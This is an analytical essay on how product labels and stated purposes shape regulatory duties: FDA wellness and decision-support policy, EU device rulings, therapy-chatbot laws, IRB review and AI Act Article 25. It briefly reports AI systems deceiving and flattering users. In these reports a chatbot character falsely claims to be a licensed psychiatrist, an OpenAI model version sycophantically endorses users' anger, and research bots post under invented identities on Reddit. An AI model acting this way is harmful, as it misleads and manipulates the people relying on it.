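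Whether a product falls under the FDA's general wellness policy depends largely on how its maker describes it. A product claimed to help treat an anxiety disorder is outside the policy, but the policy covers an app that records sleep, work and exercise, "which, as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help living well with anxiety". The FDA suggests that makers write only that healthy habits "may help" someone lower their risk of a disease or live well with it. A company that wants to avoid review can adopt this wording without changing its software.

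Some of the policy's limits apply however a product is described. The FDA gives the example of a wearable that estimates blood glucose with tiny needles. Its maker sells it for learning about nutrition and warns diabetics not to use it. That is a wellness claim, but the product isn't low-risk because it pierces the skin. For products that measure the body, the FDA considers the interface and functions as well as the advertising. A product loses the exemption if it alerts the user to take a specific clinical action.

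These limits fit sensors better than chatbots. A chatbot does not pierce the skin, and the FDA's other examples of risk are lasers, radiation, implants and electrical stimulation. The guidance leaves open whether advice to a suicidal user is a "technology that may pose a risk". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA's commissioner presented this revision and a companion one as promoting innovation in AI, although neither document specifically mentions AI. The agency issued both without seeking public comment.

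The FDA can also change how it treats a function. In July 2025 it warned WHOOP, which makes a fitness band, that the band's blood pressure feature was an unauthorised medical device, although the company presented it as a wellness feature. The FDA reasoned that estimating blood pressure is inherently linked to diagnosing high or low blood pressure. Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* explains that, under the January 2026 revision, such wearables can show blood pressure if the values are validated and the maker keeps to wellness uses. The FDA would probably have accepted WHOOP's wellness label for the same technology six months after the warning.

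### Decision support for clinicians

The 2016 law also excludes some software that advises health care professionals. As Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the rules, sets out, the software must meet all four criteria:

- it doesn't process medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors;
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or clinical guidelines;
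- it supports a professional's decision with recommendations and doesn't replace or direct their judgement;
- it lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

The criteria refer to what the maker intends, but an inspector can check much of this against the software's inputs and outputs. In one of the FDA's examples, the agency won't enforce the device rules for software that suggests an antibiotic from a patient's symptoms and history, but the rules apply if the software also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection. The agency also won't enforce the rules for a tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble, unless it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours.

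Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software that gave a single recommendation failed the third criterion for exemption from device rules, while software that gave several options could pass. This gave developers a reason to pad the list with options no doctor would choose. Since January 2026, the FDA has not enforced those rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes this as a softer stance within the same overall approach.

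This exclusion doesn't cover software for patients. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's existing device policies apply to software for patients and caregivers. A developer who wants to keep a consumer chatbot outside the device rules therefore has to rely on the wellness exclusion or on the chatbot having no medical purpose.

### Brain Products and the maker's disclaimer

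European law gives the maker's stated purpose more weight. BioSemi, a Dutch company, sold ActiveTwo, a system that records electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles. BioSemi stated on its website that the system wasn't for diagnosing or treating disease. Brain Products, a competitor whose similar equipment had medical certification, sued in Germany and argued that ActiveTwo needed certification too, because doctors could use it for diagnosis.

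Covington's *CJEU Clarifies Medical Device Borderline* (2012) explains the ruling of the Court of Justice of the European Union in case C-219/11. The court held that a product that investigates processes in the body is a medical device only if its maker intends a medical purpose. It relied partly on a 2007 amendment stating that general-purpose software is not a medical device, even when someone uses it in health care.

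The court's adviser, Advocate General Mengozzi, had proposed a safeguard under which a product that by its nature can only be for medical use would count as a medical device, whatever its maker writes. The court didn't take this up, so it left open what happens when a maker disclaims medical use and then sells to a hospital.

The case went back to the German Federal Court of Justice (BGH), which decided for BioSemi in *Messgerät II* (2013). The court held that a maker can exclude medical use if the exclusion is clear enough and not arbitrary. It had good grounds to accept BioSemi's exclusion. The company sold to research scientists, and a buyer could not diagnose a patient with ActiveTwo without installing a conversion program and another company's diagnostic software.

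The ruling therefore supports disclaimers less than it first appears to. A general chatbot answers medical questions without any conversion, and its maker sells it to everyone. There is also no sign that BioSemi changed its product or its description to avoid the rules.

In July 2026 the EU court returned to the question in a case about blank wristbands for identifying patients, whose maker had cited statistics on medication errors in its brochure. Osborne Clarke's *CJEU judgment redraws the perimeter of EU medical device rules* (2026) reports that the wristbands weren't medical devices, because a device needs both a stated medical purpose and an objective ability to serve one. The law firm adds that deleting medical language won't exempt a product that meets the definition. That goes further than the two-part test, since a product with no stated medical purpose fails the first part. The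 advice is right if customers would still understand from the remaining materials that the product is for medical use.

Whether software counts as a medical device depends on what it does. An earlier ruling, *Snitem*, held that software is a device if it uses patient data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses (Taylor Wessing, 2018). The law firm Sidley applies the two rulings to AI tools in *Is my product a medical device?*. A program that transcribes consultations can be administrative, but one that ranks possible diagnoses is more likely to be a device. Sidley suggests that makers assess each feature separately and sometimes split features into separate modules.

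### Language models that give device-like advice

Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-Like Output*, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3, when instructed to, avoid giving answers that would make them medical devices under the FDA's guidance. Weissman described the design in an interview with Penn LDI. The researchers wrote cases in which a clinician enters a patient's details, asks for advice, and asks again as the situation develops. They gave the models one or more examples of answers that met the FDA's criteria for software that is not a device. Because the models can answer the same question differently each time, the researchers ran every combination of inputs five times and recorded how often the answers met the criteria.

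Both models still gave advice that would qualify as device-like across a broad range of clinical settings, especially in emergencies. For a probable cardiac arrest, both recommended calling the emergency services and giving aspirin, which a bystander can do. Both also recommended oxygen, and Llama-3 suggested inserting an intravenous line, which only a trained clinician should do.

The study used simulated cases and two models that are now old, and the researchers restrained the models only with written instructions. A developer could train a model to refuse more firmly. The study also doesn't show how often clinicians ask for such advice or whether it helps patients.

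Weissman and colleagues worked from the guidance then in force, in which the FDA assumed that a clinician can't properly review advice in a time-critical emergency. According to a 2026 article in The National Law Review, the FDA has since removed time-critical decisions from the third criterion, so some of the answers Weissman's team counted as device-like might now pass it.

The study doesn't make GPT-4 an illegal device, because it measured output and the law depends on intended use. It does show that instructing a product not to do something is weak evidence that the product doesn't do it. Weissman suggests a new kind of authorisation for "generalized" decision support that wouldn't tie approval to a single use, though he doubts that anyone yet knows how to ensure safety across such a wide range of uses.

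### What makers say about health chatbots

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. It lets users upload their health records and helps them understand test results and prepare for appointments. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* quotes OpenAI's statement that the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

Two students of law and health policy argue in the article that this disclaimer shouldn't settle the matter. People will ask about a persistent cough or a strange mark on their skin to avoid paying for a doctor. If OpenAI built no safeguards against this, they reason, the omission is part of the product's design, and design is evidence of intended use.

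If a lack of safeguards is enough, the argument also covers search engines, which have none either. The argument is stronger for this product than for ordinary ChatGPT, because OpenAI designed a feature that reads a person's medical records, which isn't needed to answer general questions. Even so, a court that looks first at promotional claims would find a clear denial.

Character.AI, a website where users create chatbots with personalities, relies instead on describing its characters as fictional. *Health Chatbot Disputes Spark Questions Of Oversight* (Payne, 2026) reports that Pennsylvania sued the company in May 2026. A state investigator had found a character named Emilie, with about 45,000 user interactions, that claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a fake licence number. The company answered that a disclaimer in every chat tells users the characters are fictional.

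Pennsylvania sued Character.AI over the false licence under the state's law on unlicensed medical practice, so it didn't have to prove that the company intended its product for medicine. The fiction label may still help the company, since a user, not the company, wrote the character. Randi Seigel, a lawyer at Manatt, told Payne that the case raises the question of how much a developer must police its users.

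The FDA has given little guidance on any of these products, and it declined to tell Payne whether doctor chatbots fall under federal rules. Chris Robertson, a law professor at Boston University, said this allows companies to evade duties that Congress plainly authorised. A chatbot from the company Doctronic has been renewing prescriptions in Utah since January 2026, under a state pilot that covers about 190 drugs. The state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot to stop, but the state refused. Doctronic's product is openly medical, so a vague label can't explain the FDA's silence about it.

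### Therapy chatbots in Illinois and Utah

At least three US states, Illinois, Nevada and Utah, passed laws on therapy chatbots in 2025. The Illinois and Utah laws have different triggers.

Utah's law took effect in May 2025. It covers generative AI chatbots that hold conversations like those with a therapist, if the supplier claims that they can provide therapy or help manage a mental health condition, or if a reasonable person would believe that they can. Suppliers must tell users that they are dealing with AI, must not sell users' health information, and face limits on advertising in the chat. A general chatbot is outside the law as long as neither condition holds. A supplier can't avoid the second condition just by deleting the word "therapy", because the conversations themselves may lead a reasonable person to believe that the chatbot can provide it.

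Illinois went further in August 2025, when it barred anyone from providing or advertising therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Violations carry fines of up to $10,000 each. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work but can't let it conduct therapy with clients. The law defines therapy broadly, as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental health. Taken literally, this could include a general chatbot that comforts a grieving user. But the law exempts self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy, which gives developers a reason to avoid presenting their products as therapy.

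On 6 November 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI. The agency asked its advisers about a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with depression, and about versions sold without a prescription or meant for children. Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's device centre, said that the agency had authorised about 1,200 AI devices, none of them for mental health. By May 2026 it had authorised 1,430, Payne reports, but it still hadn't issued guidance that would settle the status of therapy or doctor chatbots.

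*If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (2025), a paper published a month after the meeting, argues that language models with therapy-like functions should meet medical device standards, however they are labelled. It cites documented harms, including suicides. The proposal would cover many general chatbots, because they can carry on a therapy-like conversation.

### True labels and people without care

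A wellness label can be accurate. An app that teaches breathing exercises is for relaxation, and requiring its developer to run clinical trials would protect few people. The developer of a general chatbot may likewise have had no medical purpose in mind.

General chatbots can also help people who have no alternative. Daniel Zinsmaster, a lawyer at Dinsmore & Shohl, told Payne that chatbots such as Utah's could help rural patients who lack doctors. Much of the emergency advice in Weissman's study, such as starting CPR or giving naloxone for an opioid overdose, was suitable for bystanders. A rule that made every chatbot refuse medical questions would prevent this help.

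These are good reasons to keep the duties on general chatbots light, or to write different ones for them, but they don't justify assigning duties by label. Some of the best evidence that chatbots can relieve depression comes from specialised products. In a 2025 trial with 210 adults, people who used Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College built for therapy, improved more than people on a waiting list. Staff monitored the conversations for signs of danger. That result doesn't apply to a general chatbot without such monitoring, yet a label-based rule puts the heavier duties on the product its developers tested for therapy.

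### Changed labels and withdrawn products

The clearest case so far of a company changing its wording comes from Earkick, a mental health app. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that its makers had at first avoided the word "therapist", then adopted it when users began writing it in reviews, so that the app would appear in searches. That month, weeks after the Illinois law took effect, they stopped using therapy and medical terms. The website's description changed from an "empathetic AI counselor" to a "chatbot for self care".

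The timing fits the law, and nothing in the report suggests that the chatbot itself had changed. The earlier switch shows the drawback of a vaguer label, since the company had used the word "therapist" to attract customers. Earkick is only one small firm, though, and it moved from therapy to self-care, which is still a specialised product, rather than claiming to be general-purpose.

Slingshot AI, which makes the therapy chatbot Ash, chose to block users in Illinois. It told them that the law had banned apps like Ash while leaving unregulated chatbots free to cause harm. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but its description of the gap is fair, because general-purpose chatbots stayed available in Illinois.

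There is less evidence about design. Woebot, one of the first therapy chatbots, closed its app in June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news site STAT that this was largely because of the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for authorisation, and that AI was advancing faster than the regulator could handle. Regulation may not have been the only cause, because Woebot mostly used answers its staff had written in advance and faced free competitors built on language models.

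Rules contributed to the loss of Woebot, a specialised product, but its developer didn't redesign it as a general one. People can still move towards general chatbots without such a redesign, because those who lost Woebot, or lost Ash in Illinois, could open ChatGPT the same day.

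## How research avoids ethics review

In medical device law and the AI Act, a company can sometimes avoid the strict duties by not claiming a particular purpose. In the United States, by contrast, a researcher who wants to avoid ethics review has to claim a narrow, local purpose, because the main rule covers only work meant to produce general knowledge.

### What brings a study before an IRB

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee, usually at a university or hospital, that reviews research on people before it starts. The system grew out of scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. IRBs apply the Common Rule, so called because many federal agencies share it. The current text is the US Department of Health and Human Services' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2018), which took effect that July.

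A study needs review under the Common Rule only if it meets all three of these conditions:

- the institution accepts federal funds or has agreed to follow the rule;
- the work is a "systematic investigation" designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge";
- the researchers obtain information about living people by interacting with them and then use or analyse it, or they work with private information that identifies people.

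The third condition paraphrases the definition of a human subject in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020). Many low-risk studies that meet all three conditions, such as anonymous surveys of adults, are "exempt". However, *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (Kaushik, Lipton and London, 2022) points out that researchers can't declare their own work exempt. They have to describe it to an IRB, which certifies the exemption.

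Whether a project counts as research depends largely on the word "generalizable". *Key Definitions*, the University of Texas at Tyler's guide for its researchers, says that each IRB decides what the word means. A hospital that counts falls on its wards to find out which floors to repair is not doing research, but it probably is if it counts them to learn what prevents falls in hospitals generally.

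The FDA has a separate trigger that applies regardless of who funds the research. Marshall University quotes it as covering experiments that involve people and a "test article", meaning a product the agency regulates, such as a drug or device. A company testing a therapy chatbot that it admits is a medical device may therefore need IRB review even if it has never received public money. If a wellness label keeps the chatbot outside device law, the company avoids this requirement too.

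### Quality improvement

Hospitals constantly change how they work and measure the results, a practice they call quality improvement. When the health department wrote its medical privacy rules, it conceded that research is sometimes hard to distinguish from "health care operations". The law firm Bricker Graydon reproduces the passage in its compilation, *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*.

The best-known dispute concerns a checklist for inserting catheters. In the mid-2000s, researchers at Johns Hopkins University introduced it in intensive care units across Michigan and recorded infection rates, which fell sharply. The university's IRB treated the project as exempt. After a complaint, the federal Office for Human Research Protections decided in 2007 that the exemption was wrong because the project was research on patients. A few months later, the office said that hospitals could keep using the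 checklist to improve care without any review, and that the original project would probably have qualified for a quick review and a waiver of patients' consent.

The researchers had not avoided ethics review. They had asked an IRB, and federal officials rejected its answer. But the dispute shows how much depends on purpose, because doctors did the same things to the same patients whether the aim was to learn from the checklist or just to use it.

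### Public and de-identified data

Researchers who never contact anyone and use only public or anonymous data usually need no full review. *The Use of Medical Crowdfunding to Mitigate the Personal Costs of Serious Chronic Illness* reviewed 26 studies of online appeals for money to pay for treatment. In five of the studies, the researchers reported that an IRB had exempted them, for reasons including that the data were public or de-identified and that they had no contact with participants. Eleven studies didn't mention an IRB, and the other ten mentioned one but left unclear what kind of review it did.

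The five exempted studies used the rule as intended. The eleven studies that don't mention ethics review may include correct judgements, mistakes and deliberate avoidance, and a reader can't tell which is which. Public data can still hurt people, because anyone can find a patient by pasting a quotation from their appeal into a search engine. Only eight of the 26 studies described steps to protect privacy, such as changing quotations.

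### Splitting collection from analysis

Machine learning researchers often pay crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks, to write questions or label text. Kaushik and colleagues argue that these workers are human subjects if the analysis is about them, but not if it only uses information that comes from them. In one study, each worker wrote seven truths and seven lies, and the researchers analysed how lying varied with age and gender, so those workers were human subjects. Workers who label parts of speech to train a model are closer to temporary research staff, since researchers often do the same labelling and aren't considered their own research subjects.

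Universities differ on which research needs ethics review. Under Loyola University's guidance, almost any published project that involves interacting with participants counts, while Whittier College's guidance suggests that interviews about things or policies, such as cafeteria menus, may not.

The difference between data "about" people and data "from" them creates a loophole, which Kaushik and colleagues illustrate with real datasets. Several teams paid crowdworkers to write questions and other text, trained models on the results, and released the data with anonymous codes for the workers. Geva and colleagues then used the data to study the workers, training a model to predict which worker had written a given text. The first teams may not have needed review because they didn't analyse the workers, and Geva's team may not have needed it because it never interacted with them and the data were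 anonymous. A single team that did both would have needed review.

Nothing in the example suggests that anyone split the work to escape an IRB, and sharing data is normal in the field. But a single team could split a project on purpose, by filing one protocol to collect the data and a second to analyse the anonymised version. Splitting it would not change how the workers were treated, and no committee would check whether that treatment was acceptable. This matters most when the task is unpleasant, such as writing abusive messages to provoke a chatbot.

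Kaushik and colleagues propose to close the first gap by adding the word "releases" to the rule, so that collecting data about people and publishing it would need approval. That wouldn't cover a team that keeps the data to itself, so they also want IRBs to review a whole portfolio of related studies together. Portfolio review would be difficult because machine learning researchers often think of their questions only after they have the data.

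### Product tests in private companies

For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their News Feed, the page that lists friends' posts. It hid some posts containing positive words from one group and some containing negative words from another, and compared each with a group that had posts hidden at random. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand words they wrote. The paper reporting the experiment appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2014 and described it as one of the tests Facebook continually runs on its feed.

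After a public outcry over a study of Facebook users, the journal's editor-in-chief wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014) that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule. The researchers had treated users' agreement to Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Verma was concerned that this might not be fully consistent with the principles of obtaining consent and letting people opt out.

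Two of the three researchers were at Cornell University, which does have an IRB. *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* reprints Cornell's explanation that Jeffrey Hancock, the professor involved, saw only results, not data, and so wasn't directly engaged in research on people. Susan Fiske, who edited the paper for the journal, called the data a "pre-existing dataset", according to Retraction Watch, a website that follows disputes over published research. Yet the paper credits all three researchers with designing the study. A test based on who handled the data doesn't count a professor's role in designing an experiment that a company carries out.

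One argument for leaving such tests alone is that Facebook's feed has to rank posts somehow, and testing one ranking against another may be better than guessing. In a reaction collected in The Laboratorium's *The Facebook Emotional Manipulation Study Source* (2014), the legal scholar Michelle Meyer argued that an IRB could legitimately have approved the study and warned that misjudged criticism would drive such trials underground. Weeks after the outcry, the dating site OkCupid published a post titled "We Experiment On Human Beings!" about its own tests, which included telling some users a false compatibility score, while Facebook announced a stricter internal research policy that October.

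Companies now test AI products the same way. In April 2025 OpenAI tried a new version of the model behind ChatGPT on a small share of users, who seemed to like it, and then released it widely. OpenAI withdrew it within days because the model flattered people and endorsed their doubts and anger. OpenAI described the tests itself, and they weren't disguised research. As a private company testing its own product, it had no general duty to consult an IRB. Relias Media's *Social Media Study Faces Storm* quotes John Noble, a retired researcher, who said after the Facebook study that the review system followed a 1970s model and was "showing signs of wear".

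### How many studies researchers drop or move

Surveys show that review puts researchers off, but they provide little evidence about relabelling. UW-Madison (2017) surveyed researchers at the University of Wisconsin's main campus in 2016. It received 590 responses (a 47.6% response rate) and analysed 562. In the survey, 49.4% said they had "given up or almost given up" a project out of frustration with the IRB.

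That question does not separate researchers who dropped a study from those who only considered dropping one, and angry researchers may have been more likely to respond. Even if nobody who ignored the survey had done either, the figure would be about a fifth of everyone asked. The survey also excluded anyone without an active IRB protocol in the previous two years, so it missed researchers who had stopped studying people altogether.

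In written comments, one researcher reported having "farmed out" a study to another university, whose IRB approved it within three weeks with few changes. Others said they had stopped taking part in studies run jointly with other hospitals, partly because of the fees. Despite the complaints, the IRB's approval times were at or below the median for comparable universities, and about 70% of respondents found its staff very or extremely respectful.

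*Being uninformed on informed consent*, a pilot survey of medical teachers, comes closer to measuring avoidance. It asked 121 respondents what they would do in hypothetical cases. In the first case, about a third would have submitted a conference abstract without involving the IRB. The proportion was 43% at research-intensive schools and 22% at community-based ones, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The overall response rate is unknown. The answers also don't show whether respondents wanted to avoid review or thought none was needed, and the survey's title suggests that its authors suspected ignorance.

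### Review in machine learning papers

Published machine learning research rarely mentions ethics review. *Use of Formal Ethical Reviews in NLP Literature* (2021) searched 15 years of papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech, and found only a tiny share mentioned IRB approval, though the share was rising. Its authors thought it highly unlikely that researchers who had gone through review would not mention it.

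*The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023) puts the share at 0.8% and calls it unsurprising, because many of these papers involve no people. A better comparison is limited to papers whose researchers paid crowdworkers. Of 703 such papers at the leading conferences from 2015 to 2020, 14 described IRB review or an exemption, about 2%. Even this figure can't show how many researchers broke the rule, because it doesn't separate papers where researchers studied the workers from papers where they only employed them. Research groups in companies or in countries without IRBs may also have had no duty to seek review.

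Some researchers misunderstand what IRBs do. *Just What do You Think You're Doing, Dave?* (2021), which proposes an ethics checklist for the field, reports that several people at a conference meeting thought the conference's own ethics review was superfluous because American IRBs covered the same issues. But IRBs have orders not to consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings. An IRB reviewing a facial recognition study can check how it treats volunteers, but isn't supposed to consider how police will use the results.

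### The University of Zurich experiment

Review by an ethics committee is not always enough to protect the people being studied. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI to post more than a thousand comments in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the bots' invented identities included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

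The Reddit AI experiment had not been relabelled. Ho (2025) reported in the Washington Post that it was one of four linked studies in a project that a faculty ethics committee reviewed in 2024. The committee warned that the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its decisions were "not legally binding", the university told 404 Media (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reported that the researchers didn't follow the recommendations. The lead researcher received a formal warning, the team decided not to publish, and the university promised stricter review.

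An American university bound by the Common Rule would have had more power, because its IRB could have blocked the study by refusing approval. The exemption for harmless behavioural experiments wouldn't have applied, since it requires people to agree beforehand. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Swiss bioethicist Samia Hurst said that people who take part in a study provide a service and must hear about the risks, even low ones. A company that ran the same experiment on its own platform might have broken consumer or data protection law, but it wouldn't have needed IRB approval.

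### Review tied to funding

In 2020 Stanford University set up the Ethics and Society Review (ESR), which looks at risks to society, which IRBs have to leave out. One of the university's AI institutes doesn't release a grant until the researchers have finished the review, so they can't avoid it by describing their work differently. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) explain that most AI research at Stanford goes ahead without IRB review, but that researchers are often looking for funding.

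Applicants write a statement of the harms their project could cause and what they will do about them. At least two academics from different fields read it and either pass the project or ask for changes. In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for changes to all six large grants and ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every project. One team was building a sensor that detects stress at work, which an employer could use to spy on staff. The panel asked for more than a promise to take privacy seriously, and the team agreed to explain its privacy protections in every paper it published.

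Of the 35 lead researchers with small grants, 23 answered a survey, and 58% of respondents said the review had influenced the design of their project. All were willing to go through it again, perhaps because they had just received the money. Bernstein and colleagues admit that they did not measure the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and that a few had applied because of the review. The survey doesn't show whether any project did less harm as a result.

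The programme has continued, and by November 2024 it had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to a letter from Stanford HAI (2024), the institute that awards the grants. Reviewers or researchers raised bias as a risk in 80% of projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. In the letter, which advises the National Science Foundation on adopting a similar review, the institute warns that the process takes extra time and expertise. Researchers can still avoid the review by finding a different funder, which would be harder if the foundation adopted a similar rule for the whole country.

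The European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme used the same approach on a larger scale. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts* describes how applicants filled in an ethics checklist about their own work, and programme staff or outside experts then checked every proposal in line for funding, so they could catch wrong answers.

### What carries over to AI products

An AI provider can grant itself an exception under the AI Act, while a researcher needs an IRB to certify an exemption. But the Common Rule has no check on a researcher who concludes that the work isn't research on people and never contacts the board. The AI Act leaves a similar gap for providers that deny their system has a listed purpose.

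Rules with opposite triggers can also both miss the same work. Suppose the software firm tests the ranking feature of its workplace assistant on real job applicants. It can say that the test isn't meant to produce general knowledge because it concerns only the firm's own product, and that the product isn't a hiring tool because it is for any office task. Both statements could be true. The Common Rule wouldn't bind the firm anyway if it took no federal money.

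The funding condition is the part of the Common Rule that would work worst for AI, because leading developers pay for their own work and a government can't control it by withholding grants. The AI Act covers products sold in the EU whoever paid for them, though some work can avoid it through its research exemption, much as some research avoids the Common Rule. A legislature can also extend research rules to privately funded work. Maryland requires all research on people in the state to meet the federal standard, and in September 2014 two law professors, James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry, wrote to its attorney general about the companies' experiments.

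The main strength of the IRB system is that a committee can change a study before anyone gets hurt. Advance review suits a study with a fixed plan better than software that changes every few weeks. Researchers have to amend their IRB protocol whenever the design changes, and the frustration at Wisconsin suggests how developers would react if they had to do the same with each update. *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* (Dawson, Lignou and colleagues, 2019) argues that advance approval has become a box-ticking exercise for some researchers and that someone should also review studies afterwards. That later review may matter more for AI products, because how customers use an assistant becomes clear only after its release.

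Kaushik and colleagues want IRBs to assess related studies together. This remedy for split studies transfers fairly well to AI oversight when one organisation controls all the parts, and the European Commission already assesses connected modules of a hiring package together. It is harder to apply when the parts belong to separate organisations. The teams that collected the crowdworkers' text didn't know what Geva's team would do with it, and a company that sells access to a language model may know as little about a recruiter who uses it.

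## Dividing duties between model makers and those who apply the models

A supplier that doesn't know what its customers do with a product can hardly test it for every use. Article 25 of the AI Act deals with this by making customers responsible for high-risk uses that the supplier never intended. The supplier's description of its product, such as a general-purpose label, affects who has the duties when a recruiter starts ranking applicants with it, and how much help the supplier must give.

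### How a customer becomes the provider

According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the official text as amended in July 2026, a deployer, distributor or other third party takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The last of these expressly covers general-purpose AI systems. In each case, the original provider stops being the provider of that particular system.

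CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives a recruitment example. A company licenses a general chat system and builds a tool that sends it a job description, a batch of CVs and a prepared instruction, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the chat system a new purpose, even though it has changed nothing inside it.

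Yew and colleagues suggest that deployers may avoid the provider's role by limiting their technical changes, for example by prompting a model instead of training it further. That could work for a product that is already high-risk, where the test is whether the modification was substantial. It doesn't work for a general assistant, because a prompt alone can give the assistant a high-risk purpose such as hiring.

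Ordinary office use is harder to classify. In another of CERRE's cases, a company gives all its employees a general assistant. Personnel staff rank applicants themselves but use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates systematically. In a university, lecturers use the same kind of assistant to draft exam questions and model answers, then mark the exams by hand. CERRE finds it unclear whether either organisation has changed the system's intended purpose. If a few such requests are enough to change it, thousands of employers and universities will become providers without noticing, but if they aren't, a recruiter can rely heavily on the assistant's comparisons while nobody has the provider's duties.

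AI agents make these duties even harder to divide. A manager might ask an office agent to fill a vacancy by Friday, and the agent might decide on its own to search for and rank candidates. CERRE points out that Article 25 assumes somebody chose the high-risk purpose, and here it is hard to say who did.

### How a disclaimer cancels the duty to help

An employer that becomes a provider has to document and test a system somebody else built, so Article 25(2) requires the original provider to cooperate. The July 2026 amendment specified that the original provider must hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give the new provider targeted access for testing.

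None of this applies if the original provider "has clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The amendment widened this exception too, which now mentions the duty to cooperate as well as the duty to hand over documents. Read literally, the exception covers the whole paragraph, including the sentence that releases the original provider from its role. The rest of the wording suggests that legislators meant it to cover only the duty to help.

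The exception gives the firm selling the workplace assistant another reason to exclude hiring. Under paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft guidelines, an assistant sold for all uses without consistent limits is high-risk from the start, so the firm is its provider. The table assumes that an employer uses the assistant to rank applicants, and that this counts as a change of purpose unless hiring was already one of its purposes.

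| How the firm presents the assistant | Who has the provider's duties | What the firm owes the employer |
|---|---|---|
| For any office task, with no limits, if paragraph 12 stands | The firm | Everything a high-risk provider owes |
| For any office task, with no limits, if the courts reject paragraph 12 | The employer | Documents, known faults, access for testing |
| High-risk uses excluded in all its materials | The employer | Nothing under Article 25(2) |

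The exclusion is the cheapest choice for the firm however the dispute over paragraph 12 ends, and the firm may keep the subscription fee. It is the worst outcome for an employer that didn't read the terms, because the employer must show that the ranking is accurate and fair without any right to the information it needs.

One fair argument for the exception is that, without it, any customer could oblige a firm to open its files and test systems for a use the firm had forbidden. A firm with a hundred thousand customers might get many such requests. A company that plans to build a hiring product can also look for a supplier that allows this use and negotiate for help, so the exception mainly hurts customers who move into a high-risk use without planning to.

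The exception would be easier to defend if the restriction had to be effective. CERRE notes that the Act doesn't settle where a supplier must state the restriction, or whether the supplier must back it with technical safeguards. The Act also doesn't appear to require a customer who changes a system's purpose to tell the original provider. A supplier can therefore usually avoid learning what its customers do with its system.

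Yew and colleagues offer a precedent from data protection law, which gives most duties to the "controller" who decides why and how to process personal data. When students wanted information about their data, Microsoft argued that their school was the controller and had to provide it. A software supplier can have a strong legal argument for passing on a duty even when its customer is badly placed to carry it out.

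Article 25(4) may limit the effect of a disclaimer. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and any supplier of a part of it to agree in writing on the information and technical help the provider needs. It has no exception for suppliers that forbid high-risk use, and CERRE asks whether a supplier exempt from the duty to cooperate under another paragraph could still owe help under this one. The July amendment left that question open and added AI models to the supplies that need such an agreement. In March, Bertuzzi (2026) had reported in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* that parliamentary officials wanted the cooperation duties to cover providers of general-purpose models.

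Treating the written agreement as a condition for building the product could reconcile the two paragraphs. A supplier that forbids high-risk use won't sign, so a company making a hiring tool would have to find one that will. This would work for companies that set out to build hiring tools, but not for an employer whose recruiters upload CVs to an assistant it bought for email.

### Products assembled from several parts

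The Commission would assess the reformatting and scoring modules of one hiring package together. But the software firm could split its ranking tool into smaller modules that copy CVs into a template, turn a job description into a list of skills, count how many of those skills each CV mentions, and sort the CVs by that count. Its lawyers might argue that each module performs a narrow procedural task, although together they rank applicants.

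The European Commission addresses this in three paragraphs of its draft guidelines:

- Paragraph 75 treats several AI systems as one if their combined purpose or joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. This includes agents whose linked actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose.
- Paragraph 90 denies the Article 6(3) exceptions to any part of such a combination, even a part that would qualify by itself.
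- Paragraph 76 keeps the exceptions available for procedural or preparatory functions that are "genuinely separable" and don't feed outputs that materially influence an individual case.

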